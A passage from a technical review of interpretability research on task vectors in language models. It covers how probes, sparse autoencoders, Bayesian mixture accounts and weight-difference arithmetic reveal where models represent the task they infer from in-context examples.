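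The two tests also score answers differently. The lens test requires the answer's first token at the next position, while the steering test accepts the answer anywhere in a short continuation, usually of five tokens. If the answer is "Paris", a model that writes "the city of Paris" passes only the steering test.

Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs. For capitals in base Llama, the score still reached at most 7.8%, though steering usually produced the right capital. Nadaf takes this as a sign that the vector works through pathways the lens does not detect, perhaps by redirecting attention. The difference in scoring could also explain the low score, if the model often wrote something else before the capital. The result depends on the model, since steering the instruction-tuned Mistral raised the lens score for naming an object's colour from 1% to 92%.

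### What stronger decoders recover

An answer could also be present in a form the logit lens cannot read. Nadaf first tried a tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each coordinate of an intermediate state to make it resemble the final state. This analysis included 14 cases of steering without a readable answer, instead of 10, and the tuned lens brought only one of them above the threshold.

A nonlinear probe did better. Nadaf trained a small neural network to predict the answer from the activations and tested it on unseen inputs. Nadaf also trained a control probe on the same inputs with shuffled answers. An answer counted as readable if the real probe ranked it in the top ten for at least 10% of inputs and beat the control by at least five percentage points. By this standard, the answer was readable in five of the ten cases, shown in the first five rows below.

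| Task and model | Steering | Logit lens | Probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, Llama base | 88% | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% |
| Category, Llama base | 40% | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% |
| First letter, Llama instruct | 96% | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% |
| First letter, Gemma instruct | 100% | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% |
| Capital, Mistral instruct | 54% | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| First letter, Llama base | 46% | 0.0% | 33.1% | 30.9% |
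| Colour, Llama base | 48% | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| Colour, Gemma instruct | 90% | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% |
| Colour, Mistral instruct | 88% | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| Synonym, Mistral instruct | 44% | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% |

Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder, but for the three that involve colours, the test could not have detected colour information even if it was there. The answers include only about eight colours, so a probe with ten guesses can score highly without using the input, as the control probe did.

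The probe also failed on some tasks where the plain lens succeeded. On plurals, the probe scored 0% in both Gemma models, while the lens scored 80% and 90%. The probe probably failed because each noun has its own plural, so it had to produce words it had never learned to output. Its failures are therefore weak evidence that an answer is absent.

### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

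Probes and the logit lens look for something the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a set of features from the activations. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild each activation $x$ from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

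Here $f$ lists how strongly each feature is active, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text where it is most active, and test it by adding or removing its direction.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used this method to take task vectors apart, mainly in Gemma 1 2B. Passing a task vector straight through the autoencoder gave a cluttered result, partly because a vector averaged over many prompts is unlike the activations it was trained on. They therefore adjusted the feature weights $\theta$ to minimise

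$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

The first term is the model's error on the task when it is given no examples and is steered with the vector rebuilt from $\theta$. The second term penalises large weights and drives most of them to zero. This removed about 70% of the active features while keeping or improving the vector's effect.

Many of the remaining features were active just before the model had to carry out the task. In ordinary text, an antonym feature was active on "and" in "hot and cold", before "cold" appeared. In prompts with examples, 90% of the activation of these execution features fell on the arrows. Adding one of these features to a prompt without examples usually improved performance on a single task, or on a group of related tasks such as translations into English.

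Kharlapenko and colleagues also found detection features, which activate when the text has just completed an instance of the task. About 97% of these features' activation fell on the answers in the examples. Steering with them worked best at layer 11, one layer before the best layer for the execution features.

To test whether detection and execution features are connected, the researchers removed the strongest detection feature for each task and measured the activity of the matching execution feature. They kept the attention patterns fixed, so the change could affect the information that attention heads copied but not the positions they copied it from. The execution features became much less active, except on two tasks: naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

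This result is evidence that at least some of the readable information earlier in the prompt affects the model's behaviour. The detection features are active on the example answers, which Li and colleagues did not patch, and these features help activate the ones at the arrow that carry out the task. A state can therefore help determine which task the model performs without being sufficient to determine it alone.

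### What happens when researchers remove features

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures how removing features affects accuracy in Gemma 2 2B. In one task, each prompt linked arbitrary labels to sets of trigger words, and the model had to give the label for the triggers in a new list. The researchers selected nine features active on nearly all of these prompts and removed them at the last token. On queries the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

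Removing the selected features hurt performance more than removing matched features on all four tasks and with all three types of autoencoder, but the effect varied widely in size. In the weakest case, a copying task, accuracy fell only to 95.7%. Hoang and colleagues selected features that were active throughout a task, and some of these were active in several tasks. The experiment therefore shows that the model depends on these features, but not that it uses them to identify which task to do.

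Most of these features had no consistent effect on the output. Of the 80 whose effects the researchers could classify, 74 had diffuse effects and only three pushed the output in one stable direction. This makes sense for a feature involved in copying, which has to promote a different word in each prompt. It also suggests why looking for an answer is a poor way to find the state that sets a task.

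Removing a feature that tracks the task can leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers that had learned to add selected numbers in modular arithmetic. A few of the several hundred features closely tracked properties such as how many numbers were marked for selection. Setting these features to zero barely changed accuracy at any stage of training.

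### How readability relates to performance

Han, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that models generally perform better on tasks that are easier to read from their activations. Probe accuracy can therefore be informative about performance, even if a probe can also succeed on information the model does not use.

The experiments used two groups of six tasks with similar inputs. In one group, the model had to find the first word of a given type in a sentence, such as the first noun. In the other, it had to combine two binary numbers with a logical operation such as AND or XOR. Each group also had a "null" class with random answers.

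To measure how readable a task was, they took the state just before the answer from 100 prompts per task. For each state, they found the ten most similar others and predicted its task by majority vote. Task decodability is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{TD} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(h,z) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}[\hat{z} = z]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of tested states, $h$ is a state, $z$ is its true task and $\hat{z}$ is the predicted task. The score depends on which tasks are compared, because a task is easier to identify among very different ones.

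In Llama 3.1 8B, tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy. The same was true in Llama 3.1 70B, three sizes of Gemma 2 and Mamba 8B, which is not a transformer. During the training of OLMo 7B, decodability and accuracy rose together. Patching also helped more on tasks whose states were well separated. Inserting the average state for the correct task improved accuracy by up to about 14% on tasks such as AND, but by only about 2% on tasks such as XOR, whose states overlapped with the null class.

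This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues because Han and colleagues measured the state just before the answer, which is the one that can transfer the task. A clearer signal there may well reflect a better task vector. A probe at an earlier token could be just as accurate while reading a copy of the task information that has little effect on behaviour.

Even just before the answer, readable task information is not enough to drive the model's behaviour. Han and colleagues fine-tuned either the first or the last ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and separately tried a prompt designed to make the task easier to infer.

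| Change | Word type, decodability | Word type, accuracy | Binary, decodability | Binary, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Clearer prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

On the word-type tasks, the clearer prompt made the task almost perfectly decodable but raised accuracy by only nine points. The model seems to have identified the task without being able to do it well. On the binary tasks, tuning the last ten layers raised accuracy by 40 points. This tuning could not change decodability, which was measured at an earlier layer, so the tuned layers had evidently become better at using the information they received.

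A model may not need to separate its tasks if one procedure works for several of them. Han and colleagues trained a small transformer on a mixture of linear, sparse linear and leaky ReLU regression (a nonlinear variant). It learned all three, but its internal states for them largely overlapped, and it used many of the same attention heads for each. They also trained a model on four kinds of sparse regression, each using a different subset of the inputs. Its states for the four tasks separated during training as its errors fell. Patching in the state for the wrong subset then made its predictions much worse.

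## Mixtures of tasks and the limits of one vector

A prompt can be ambiguous about its task. For example, "put → put" could show either copying or the past tense. In most experiments so far, the prompt pointed to a single task, so the extracted vector had only one task to represent. When the prompt fits several tasks, a model might represent only the most likely one, or its activations might represent several at once with different weights.

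### A weighted sum of task vectors

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) give a formula for the second possibility in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They assume that a hidden task generates each sequence. In their simplest case, each task is a loaded die. Someone picks a die and rolls it many times, and the model is given only the results. To predict the next roll well, the model has to infer which die is in use.

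Let $h_t$ be the residual stream at some layer after $t$ tokens, and $\mu_t$ its average over all sequences. The vector for task $k$ is the gap between the task's own average and the overall average, once the sequence is long enough to settle the question:

$$\theta_k = \lim_{t \to \infty} \big( \mathbb{E}[h_t \mid \text{task } k] - \mu_t \big)$$

At any earlier point, Yan and colleagues propose that the activation is approximately

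$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\, \theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\nu_{s_t}$ is a vector for the current token $s_t$. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are never negative and add up to one. They also match the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each task given the tokens so far:

$$\beta_{t,k} \approx P(\text{task } k \mid s_1 \ldots s_t) = \frac{\pi_k\, p_k(s_1 \ldots s_t)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p_j(s_1 \ldots s_t)}$$

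Here $\pi_k$ is the share of training sequences that come from task $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability that task $k$ would produce this sequence.

Suppose die A shows a six 60% of the time, die B shows one 20% of the time, and the two dice are equally common. Let the task vectors be $\theta_A = (10, -5)$ and $\theta_B = (-10, 5)$. After one six, the weight on A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the task part of the activation is 0.75 × (10, −5) + 0.25 × (−10, 5) = (5, −2.5).

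| Rolls so far | Weight on A | Weight on B | Task part of activation | Chance of a six next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | (0, 0) | 40% |
| Six | 0.75 | 0.25 | (5, −2.5) | 50% |
| Six, six | 0.90 | 0.10 | (8, −4) | 56% |
| Six, six, two | 0.82 | 0.18 | (6.4, −3.2) | 53% |

The last column averages the two dice's predictions using the same weights. After two sixes, for instance, the average is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%. If the overall mean is (1, 1) and the vector for a six is (0, 3), the full activation is then (1, 1) + (8, −4) + (0, 3) = (9, 0).

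Yan and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, two more transformer layers are enough to turn such an activation into the correct Bayesian prediction. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, so experiments are needed to determine whether training finds them.

The experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on dice, linear regression and Markov chains, which are sequences where each symbol's probabilities depend only on the symbol before it. With three tasks, the task and the current token together explained more than 90% of the variation in the activations by the end of a sequence. Earlier in the sequence, the weighted sum fitted well in most layers, and the weights followed the true posterior as evidence built up. The fit was poorer near the output. In the last two layers of the Markov-chain model, the sum explained only 60% and 52% of the variation, because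 the current token's effect there depends on the task, so the two effects can't simply be added.

To test whether the model uses these weights, the researchers replaced the task part of the activation with a random mixture. They compared the output with the prediction that this mixture implies, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The intervention reduced the divergence from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. The divergence was 0.14 to 0.20 when they attached the vectors to the wrong tasks or rotated them within the same plane, so the individual vectors matter as well as the plane they lie in.

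### Tasks that were not in the training data

A weighted sum of three task vectors always lies inside the triangle they form, so it has no place for a fourth die with very different odds. But a model can predict an unfamiliar die without identifying it, by counting. If all sets of odds are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for face $a$ after $t$ rolls is

$$\frac{n_a + 1}{t + 6}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of times the face has come up. Four sixes in ten rolls give 5/16, or about 31%.

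Yan and colleagues trained models on three main tasks, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 rarer tasks, which shared the other 10%. When there were few rare tasks, the models behaved as if every sequence came from a task they had memorised. When there were many, the models relied on statistics of the sequence itself, such as the counts above, and so could handle new tasks. This change seems to have occurred because each rare task received so little data, since it disappeared when the researchers kept the amount per task constant.

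In the models that could handle new tasks, the activations on those tasks were nearly orthogonal to the main task vectors. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence by itself, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal to any given one. However, the overlap was high early in training and fell as the models learned to handle new tasks.

They also removed two sets of directions from the middle layers, one containing the task vectors and the other containing directions that mattered for the rare tasks. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each removal destroyed. A figure above 100% means the model did worse than it would have with no context.

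| Data | Task-vector directions removed: main tasks | Task-vector directions removed: new tasks | Second set removed: main tasks | Second set removed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Removing random directions instead of the second set destroyed only 2–3%. The two abilities can therefore be damaged almost independently. The researchers searched for the second set only among directions orthogonal to the task vectors, so the table is not separate evidence that the two are orthogonal.

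### Brackets, words and personas

The formula assumes that the task and a short stretch of recent text are enough to predict what comes next. Yan and colleagues built a dataset where this assumption fails. Each hidden task was a balanced string of 20 brackets, like "(()())" but longer, scattered among random digits. To predict a bracket, the model may need to match it with one that appeared much earlier.

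At positions that required such matching, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the activations. The model instead stored the whole sequence of brackets so far. That sequence left about 3% of the variation unexplained, while the number of brackets still open left 58–84%. Such a model has no stable vector for the task, however long the text. The counting tasks that were hard to transfer in Gemma 3 may be a related case. The formula still held for sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous ten, so long memory alone does not cause the problem.

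The evidence for pretrained models is less direct. The researchers tested 12 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 12 of the word tasks that Todd and colleagues had used and on unnatural versions made by altering the input words or the answers. As the number of ordinary examples grew, the activations in the middle layers moved towards the vector for the right task. On the unnatural versions, they stayed nearly orthogonal to the task vectors. Gemma 3 4B was the only exception. The researchers did not change any activations in this experiment, so it cannot show that the models use the weights.

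In a second test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct received up to 128 statements from one of three personas. The weight on the correct persona rose gradually from one third to 0.95, as expected. This result cannot confirm that the weights are Bayesian, because nobody knows the correct posterior for such text.

### Switching between Markov chains by patching

A model can build a weighted representation of this kind by averaging. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traced the steps in a two-layer transformer trained on a fixed set of ten-symbol Markov chains. When the set was small, the model learned to identify the chain and apply the probabilities it had stored for it.

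The first layer looks at each symbol together with the one before it and turns the pair into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. Attention in the second layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the final perceptron combines the average with the current symbol to predict the next one:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

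The average $\varphi_n$ is the task vector, $\psi$ is the computation of the final perceptron, and $\hat{\pi}_n$ is the predicted distribution over the next symbol. The function $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear because the average of a linear code would record only how often each symbol occurred, so it could not distinguish two chains that use every symbol equally often but in a different order.

Gibson and colleagues then took $\varphi$ from a sequence generated by chain B and patched it into a run on a sequence from chain A. The model predicted the next symbol using chain B's probabilities. The current symbol reached the perceptron by a separate path, so the patch changed the rule but not the symbol the model applied it to. Hendel and colleagues had proposed the same separation between task and query for language models.

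During training, the information in $\varphi$ about the chain's identity approached its maximum of $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ chains, or six bits for 64. A linear analysis indicated that $\varphi$ encodes the posterior over chains rather than the raw counts of symbol pairs, consistent with Yan and colleagues' formula.

The same architecture does not always form a task vector. With more than about 94 chains in the training set, it first learned an induction head, which looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. With up to an estimated 7,000 chains, longer training then replaced the induction head with the task vector. Beyond that number, the model seems unable to store the chains reliably and would keep the induction head. So whether a small model has one compact state that sets its rule can depend on how many rules it saw in training and how long it trained.

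### Several tasks in one prompt

Prompts can also contain examples of more than one task. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B on prompts that mixed three or four tasks, with 20 examples of each in random order. In one set, each example gave the sum of two numbers in digits, English, French or Spanish. For the query "91 + 83", Llama 3 70B assigned the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%.

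In all four sets of tasks, every model gave appreciable probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks, but none divided the probability evenly. GPT-3.5, for example, gave much more probability to a country's capital than to its continent or its capitalised name. When the tasks were to give a word's first or last letter, all three models gave almost no probability to the answers for the last-letter tasks.

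Xiong and colleagues describe this as doing several tasks simultaneously. That is partly fair, because a model cannot give a high probability to the correct sum in Spanish without computing at least the start of it. But the model writes only one answer, and after the first token it tends to continue with a single task, which the researchers call "generation collapse".

A model can divide its predictions between tasks without being trained on mixed prompts. A GPT-2 model with about 86 million parameters was trained to return one character from a string of eight, and each training prompt used only one position. When a prompt mixed equal numbers of examples returning the second and the sixth character, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50%. As the proportions varied, the probabilities roughly matched them.

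This proportional response differs from the posterior in the dice example. A model that assumed one task for the whole prompt should become almost certain of whichever task had more examples. If each example had a 1% chance of arising under the wrong task, 12 examples against 8 would favour the majority task by 100 million to one. The GPT-2 model behaved more as if each new line could come from either task, in proportion to the lines before it. Simply averaging over examples, as in the model of Gibson and colleagues, might produce that behaviour. How a few conflicting examples can change which task the model performs therefore depends on how it combines evidence, the subject of the section after next.

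To look for the mixture inside a model, Xiong and colleagues extracted task vectors from Llama 3 8B with the method of Hendel and colleagues. In a two-dimensional projection, the vectors from mixed prompts lay between those of the separate tasks, at positions that matched the proportions of examples. The researchers then blended two single-task vectors,

$$V_\lambda = \lambda V_1 + (1 - \lambda) V_2$$

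and patched the result into prompts without examples. The model gave probability to both answers, so blending is enough to produce a mixture of tasks. But it reproduced the effect of mixed examples only in part. More of the probability went to irrelevant outputs, and the probabilities of the two answers followed $\lambda$ less closely. When the tasks were translating a number into German and into Italian, irrelevant outputs took a large share, though the two correct answers were still usually the top two. The patch changes one position, whereas in a real mixed prompt later layers can also attend to the examples themselves, which could account for some of the difference.

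Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen 1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mixtures of six operations on a two-digit number, such as doubling and squaring it. The larger models generally had more of the six correct answers among their six most likely outputs, and they matched the proportions of examples of each operation more closely.

### Nine tasks in one vector

A blend divides its weight among tasks, so each task gets a weaker signal. But a vector with thousands of components might also store several tasks side by side at full strength. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues, 2026) tested how many tasks a single vector could hold.

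Their main experiment compressed one written instruction into one vector. A small network gave a weight to the activation of each token in the instruction at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers added up the weighted activations and placed the sum on a placeholder token at layer 2 of a new run, which contained an input such as "Italy" but no instruction. On the eight kinds of task used to train the small network, accuracy was 85% with the vector, 87% with the full instruction and 34% with neither. On three new tasks, the figures were 63%, 95% and 18%. A single vector can replace a short instruction almost completely, at least for the kinds of task the small network was trained on.

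The capacity test used gradient descent, without the compressor, to find one vector that worked for several tasks at once. There was no measurable loss of accuracy with up to nine tasks, in either Llama 3.1 8B or the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. The test did not go beyond nine tasks, so the limit is unknown.

However, each query in this test named its task by number, as in "Task 3: France". The vector had to link each number to a task, like a numbered list of instructions, and the query determined which task applied. The test shows that a model can read nine tasks out of one vector, but optimisation produced that vector, and there is no evidence that an ordinary prompt would lead a model to pack nine tasks into one activation.

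### The rank-one limit

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a single injected vector has a much tighter limit. They began with simplified transformers whose attention has no softmax. Given examples $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$, the best single-layer model of this kind predicts the answer to a query $x$ as $Wx$, where

$$W \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

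Each term in the sum is a rank-one matrix, so all its outputs are multiples of a single vector. Adding the terms for many examples gives a higher-rank matrix, which can send different inputs in different directions.

The researchers conjecture that an injected task vector acts as one example, made by blending the original ones with weights $\beta_i$:

$$x_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad y_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i, \qquad W \propto y_{\text{tv}}\, x_{\text{tv}}^\top$$

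With only one example left, $W$ has rank one. To find a task that such a matrix cannot do, they combined a mapping with its inverse. In a prompt such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to change lower case to upper case and upper case to lower case, so the same matrix must satisfy both $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$.

If a rank-one matrix $W = uv^\top$ swaps two nonzero vectors $x$ and $y$, then $y = u\,(v^\top x)$ and $x = u\,(v^\top y)$. Both vectors are multiples of $u$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice returns $x$, so $c^2 = 1$ and $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$. A rank-one matrix can therefore leave a vector unchanged or reverse its sign, but it cannot swap two linearly independent vectors.

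Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama 7B, using ten examples per prompt. The table gives accuracy with the examples in the prompt and with the task vector alone.

| Pair | Forward: examples | Forward: vector | Reverse: examples | Reverse: vector | Two-way: examples | Two-way: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 83% | 84% | 82% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
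| English and Italian | 84% | 78% | 82% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| English and Spanish | 92% | 88% | 89% | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Present and "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 100% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Present and past tense | 98% | 91% | 99% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Present and past participle | 82% | 82% | 94% | 65% | 55% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 88% | 78% | 94% | 89% | 76% | 51% |

The vector works well for each direction separately but poorly on the two-way task. In the letter task, it usually led to the right letter, but the case was right only about half the time. The two-way task is also harder when the model is given examples instead of the vector, so the vector accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy. Still, the vector recovered only 51–67% of the accuracy that examples gave on two-way tasks, compared with 69–101% on one-way tasks.

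As the researchers expected, there were two exceptions. The vector scored 98% on copying a letter, where $y = x$, and 73% on antonyms, which they treat as $y = -x$. With examples, the scores were 100% and 83%.

The experiment shows a real weakness, but the rank-one argument may not explain it. Taken literally, the argument also rules out ordinary one-way tasks. If all outputs are multiples of $y_{\text{tv}}$, the vector cannot map "Egypt" to "Cairo" and "Peru" to "Lima" when those answers point in different directions. But task vectors do this easily, because they only have to select a mapping already stored in the weights. A model could in principle store a two-way mapping in its weights and select it in the same way.

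Another possible explanation is that the vector for a two-way prompt is a half-and-half mixture of two tasks, like the mixtures in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues. Such a prompt contains roughly equal numbers of examples of two familiar tasks, such as "make upper case" and "make lower case". For the query "D", one task gives "d" and the other gives "D", so the model would choose the right case about half the time. The exceptions also fit this explanation. "Copy" and "give the opposite" are each a single familiar task that works in both directions, so there is nothing to blend. Blending seems a more natural explanation than requiring "happy" and "sad" to have opposite vectors, since antonyms appear in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors.

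The two explanations lead to different predictions. If blending is the cause, the vector from a two-way prompt should lie about midway between the two one-way vectors, and a model trained on many two-way tasks should be able to form a vector that works. If the rank-one explanation is right, further training should not help as long as the vector still acts as a single example. Dong and colleagues did not test either prediction.

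### Models in which no single layer holds the task

Some models never represent the task in one place. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on linear regression. Each prompt gave pairs of inputs $x$ and outputs $y = w^\top x$, where the weights $w$ defined the task and changed with each prompt. They saved the activation at an output token and patched it into a prompt that contained only a new input.

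In a three-layer model, the second layer held a usable task vector. Patching it in gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing, though giving the model the examples themselves produced a lower error. In models with four or more layers, the task information was spread across layers rather than concentrated in one. Yang and colleagues suggest that a deeper model has less need for a stored summary because it can work out the answer directly from the examples. As examples were added, the vector was clearest just before the error leveled off, and it often became less distinct after that.

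The result depends on the task as well as the depth. In six-layer models, the vector usually worked best when taken from the third layer if the outputs were $\sin(w^\top x)$, but a layer near the end was best when the task was to multiply and shift whole numbers. In eight-layer models, patching did little better than guessing on all three tasks, even though the models could learn the tasks from examples.

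Task vectors also depended on prompt format, forming only when each output directly followed its input. When an arrow-like token separated the two, as in the language-model experiments, Yang and colleagues found no sign of task vectors. They suggest that a pretrained language model already associates such a token with a mapping, while in a model trained from scratch the token is only a spacer.

These models are tiny, and regression is unlike most language tasks. But the results show that a model can perform a task well from examples without having a compact task vector. When a vector fails in a larger model, as often happened in Da Silva and colleagues' tests, the task representation may be spread over several layers or positions.

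### Using more than one vector

One remedy is to train the model to put its task in a known place. Yang and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\ell\big(M(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big)}_{\text{with examples}} + \underbrace{\ell\big(M(x_{\text{test}}; \tau),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big)}_{\text{with only the vector}}$$

Here $M$ is the model, $P_i$ is a prompt with $i$ examples and a new input $x_{i+1}$, $f$ is the task, and $\tau$ is the activation at a layer chosen in advance. The second term rewards the model for answering correctly from $\tau$ without the examples. After this training, patching worked nearly as well as giving the examples in the eight-layer models, if the chosen layer was in the middle or later. Accuracy with examples did not fall, and the models often did better on unfamiliar prompts, such as ones where the rule changed partway through.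 Having the task at a known layer would also help people monitor it, but it would equally help anyone trying to switch it. We can learn little from this method about existing language models, because their developers did not train them this way.

Dong and colleagues tried injecting several vectors into a trained model. In prompts with a few ordinary examples, they replaced the activation at every arrow with a task vector from a different ten-example prompt. The next table shows accuracy on the two-way tasks in Llama 13B.

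| Examples in prompt | No vector | Vector at last arrow | Vectors at all arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors added only one or two percentage points. Five vectors should have helped more if the main problem were that one vector counts as one example. Each came from the same kind of mixed prompt, so if they were all blends of the two directions, adding more would not specify which direction to use.

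Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, used a different vector at each layer. Instead of giving equal weight to a few chosen heads, as a function vector does, their method keeps every head and learns how much each should count. For layer $\ell$, the vector is

$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar{a}_{\ell j}$$

where $\bar{a}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ on prompts for the task and $\omega_{\ell j}$ is its learned weight. In GPT-J, the method learns 448 numbers per task, one for each head, while the model itself stays fixed. The training prompts had shuffled answers, which forced the vectors to supply the task. The table shows some of the results for GPT-J on prompts without examples.

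| Task | Function vector | Overwriting the last token | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 35.2% | 29.6% | 53.5% |
| English to French | 23.4% | 25.4% | 53.5% |
| Product to company | 29.3% | 28.7% | 66.4% |
| Person to occupation | 4.3% | 8.1% | 36.3% |
| Sentiment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Finding a place name | 37.9% | 27.2% | 27.3% |

The learned vectors had the highest accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons, which covered 15 tasks with and without examples. They also worked on regression tasks in small GPT-2 models, where function vectors helped only with some kinds of function. Part of the advantage comes from training, since Saglam and colleagues collected 10,000 samples for each task and optimised the weights on the correct answers. The gains show that the heads' outputs contain more usable task information than the simpler methods extract, but the model may not combine those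 outputs in the same way when it reads a prompt.

A further option is to let the vector depend on the query. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines the ideal vector as the difference between the model's state with examples and its state without them:

$$v = h_{\text{examples}} - h_{\text{no examples}}$$

This difference can vary between queries, and a constant vector can capture only the part that stays the same. The researchers trained a two-layer network on 256 unlabeled queries to predict the difference for each query, and it was more accurate than their simpler method. Such a network could in principle solve the two-way letter task by producing one vector for "d" and another for "D". But the network would then be selecting which direction to apply, and each vector would represent only the half of the task that the current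 query needs.

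## Task arithmetic on a model's weights

Activation task vectors leave a model's weights alone. Fine-tuning produces a different kind of vector, the change in the weights themselves. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that people can add and subtract these changes to give a model abilities or remove them. They defined

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda \tau$$

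where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are the pretrained weights, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the weights after fine-tuning on a task, and $\theta$ are the weights of the model to edit. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit, and the researchers chose it using held-out data. With $\lambda = 1$, adding $\tau$ to the pretrained model simply gives the fine-tuned model.

Papers on this method usually call $\tau$ a "task vector", but "weight-difference vector" is less confusing. It has one entry for every weight in the model, and applying it affects the model's response to every prompt.

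### Addition, negation and analogy

Suppose a model has only two weights, which start at (1, 1). Fine-tuning on photos of cars moves them to (3, 1), and fine-tuning on handwritten digits moves them to (1, 4). The weight-difference vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 3). Adding both to the pretrained weights gives (3, 4), which should handle both tasks. Subtracting only the car vector from the pretrained weights gives (−1, 1), which should be worse at cars and no worse at digits.

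An analogy between tasks can be used to estimate the vector for a task that has no labelled data. Suppose that training on the plain text of Amazon reviews gives the vector (1, 0), training to label the sentiment of Amazon reviews gives (1, 2), and training on the plain text of Yelp reviews gives (3, 0). The estimated vector for Yelp sentiment is (1, 2) + (3, 0) − (1, 0) = (3, 2).

The main experiments in 2022 used CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the possible classes. The eight tasks included recognizing cars, digits, traffic signs and types of land in satellite images. When Ilharco and colleagues added the vectors for two tasks, the merged model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separate fine-tuned models. The best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%.

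They tested subtraction by removing each task in turn and measuring accuracy on both that task and ImageNet, a general image dataset. The table gives averages for the largest CLIP model. "Gradient ascent" means training the model to do badly on the task.

| Edit | Accuracy on the removed task | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Subtract the weight-difference vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
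| Apply a random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

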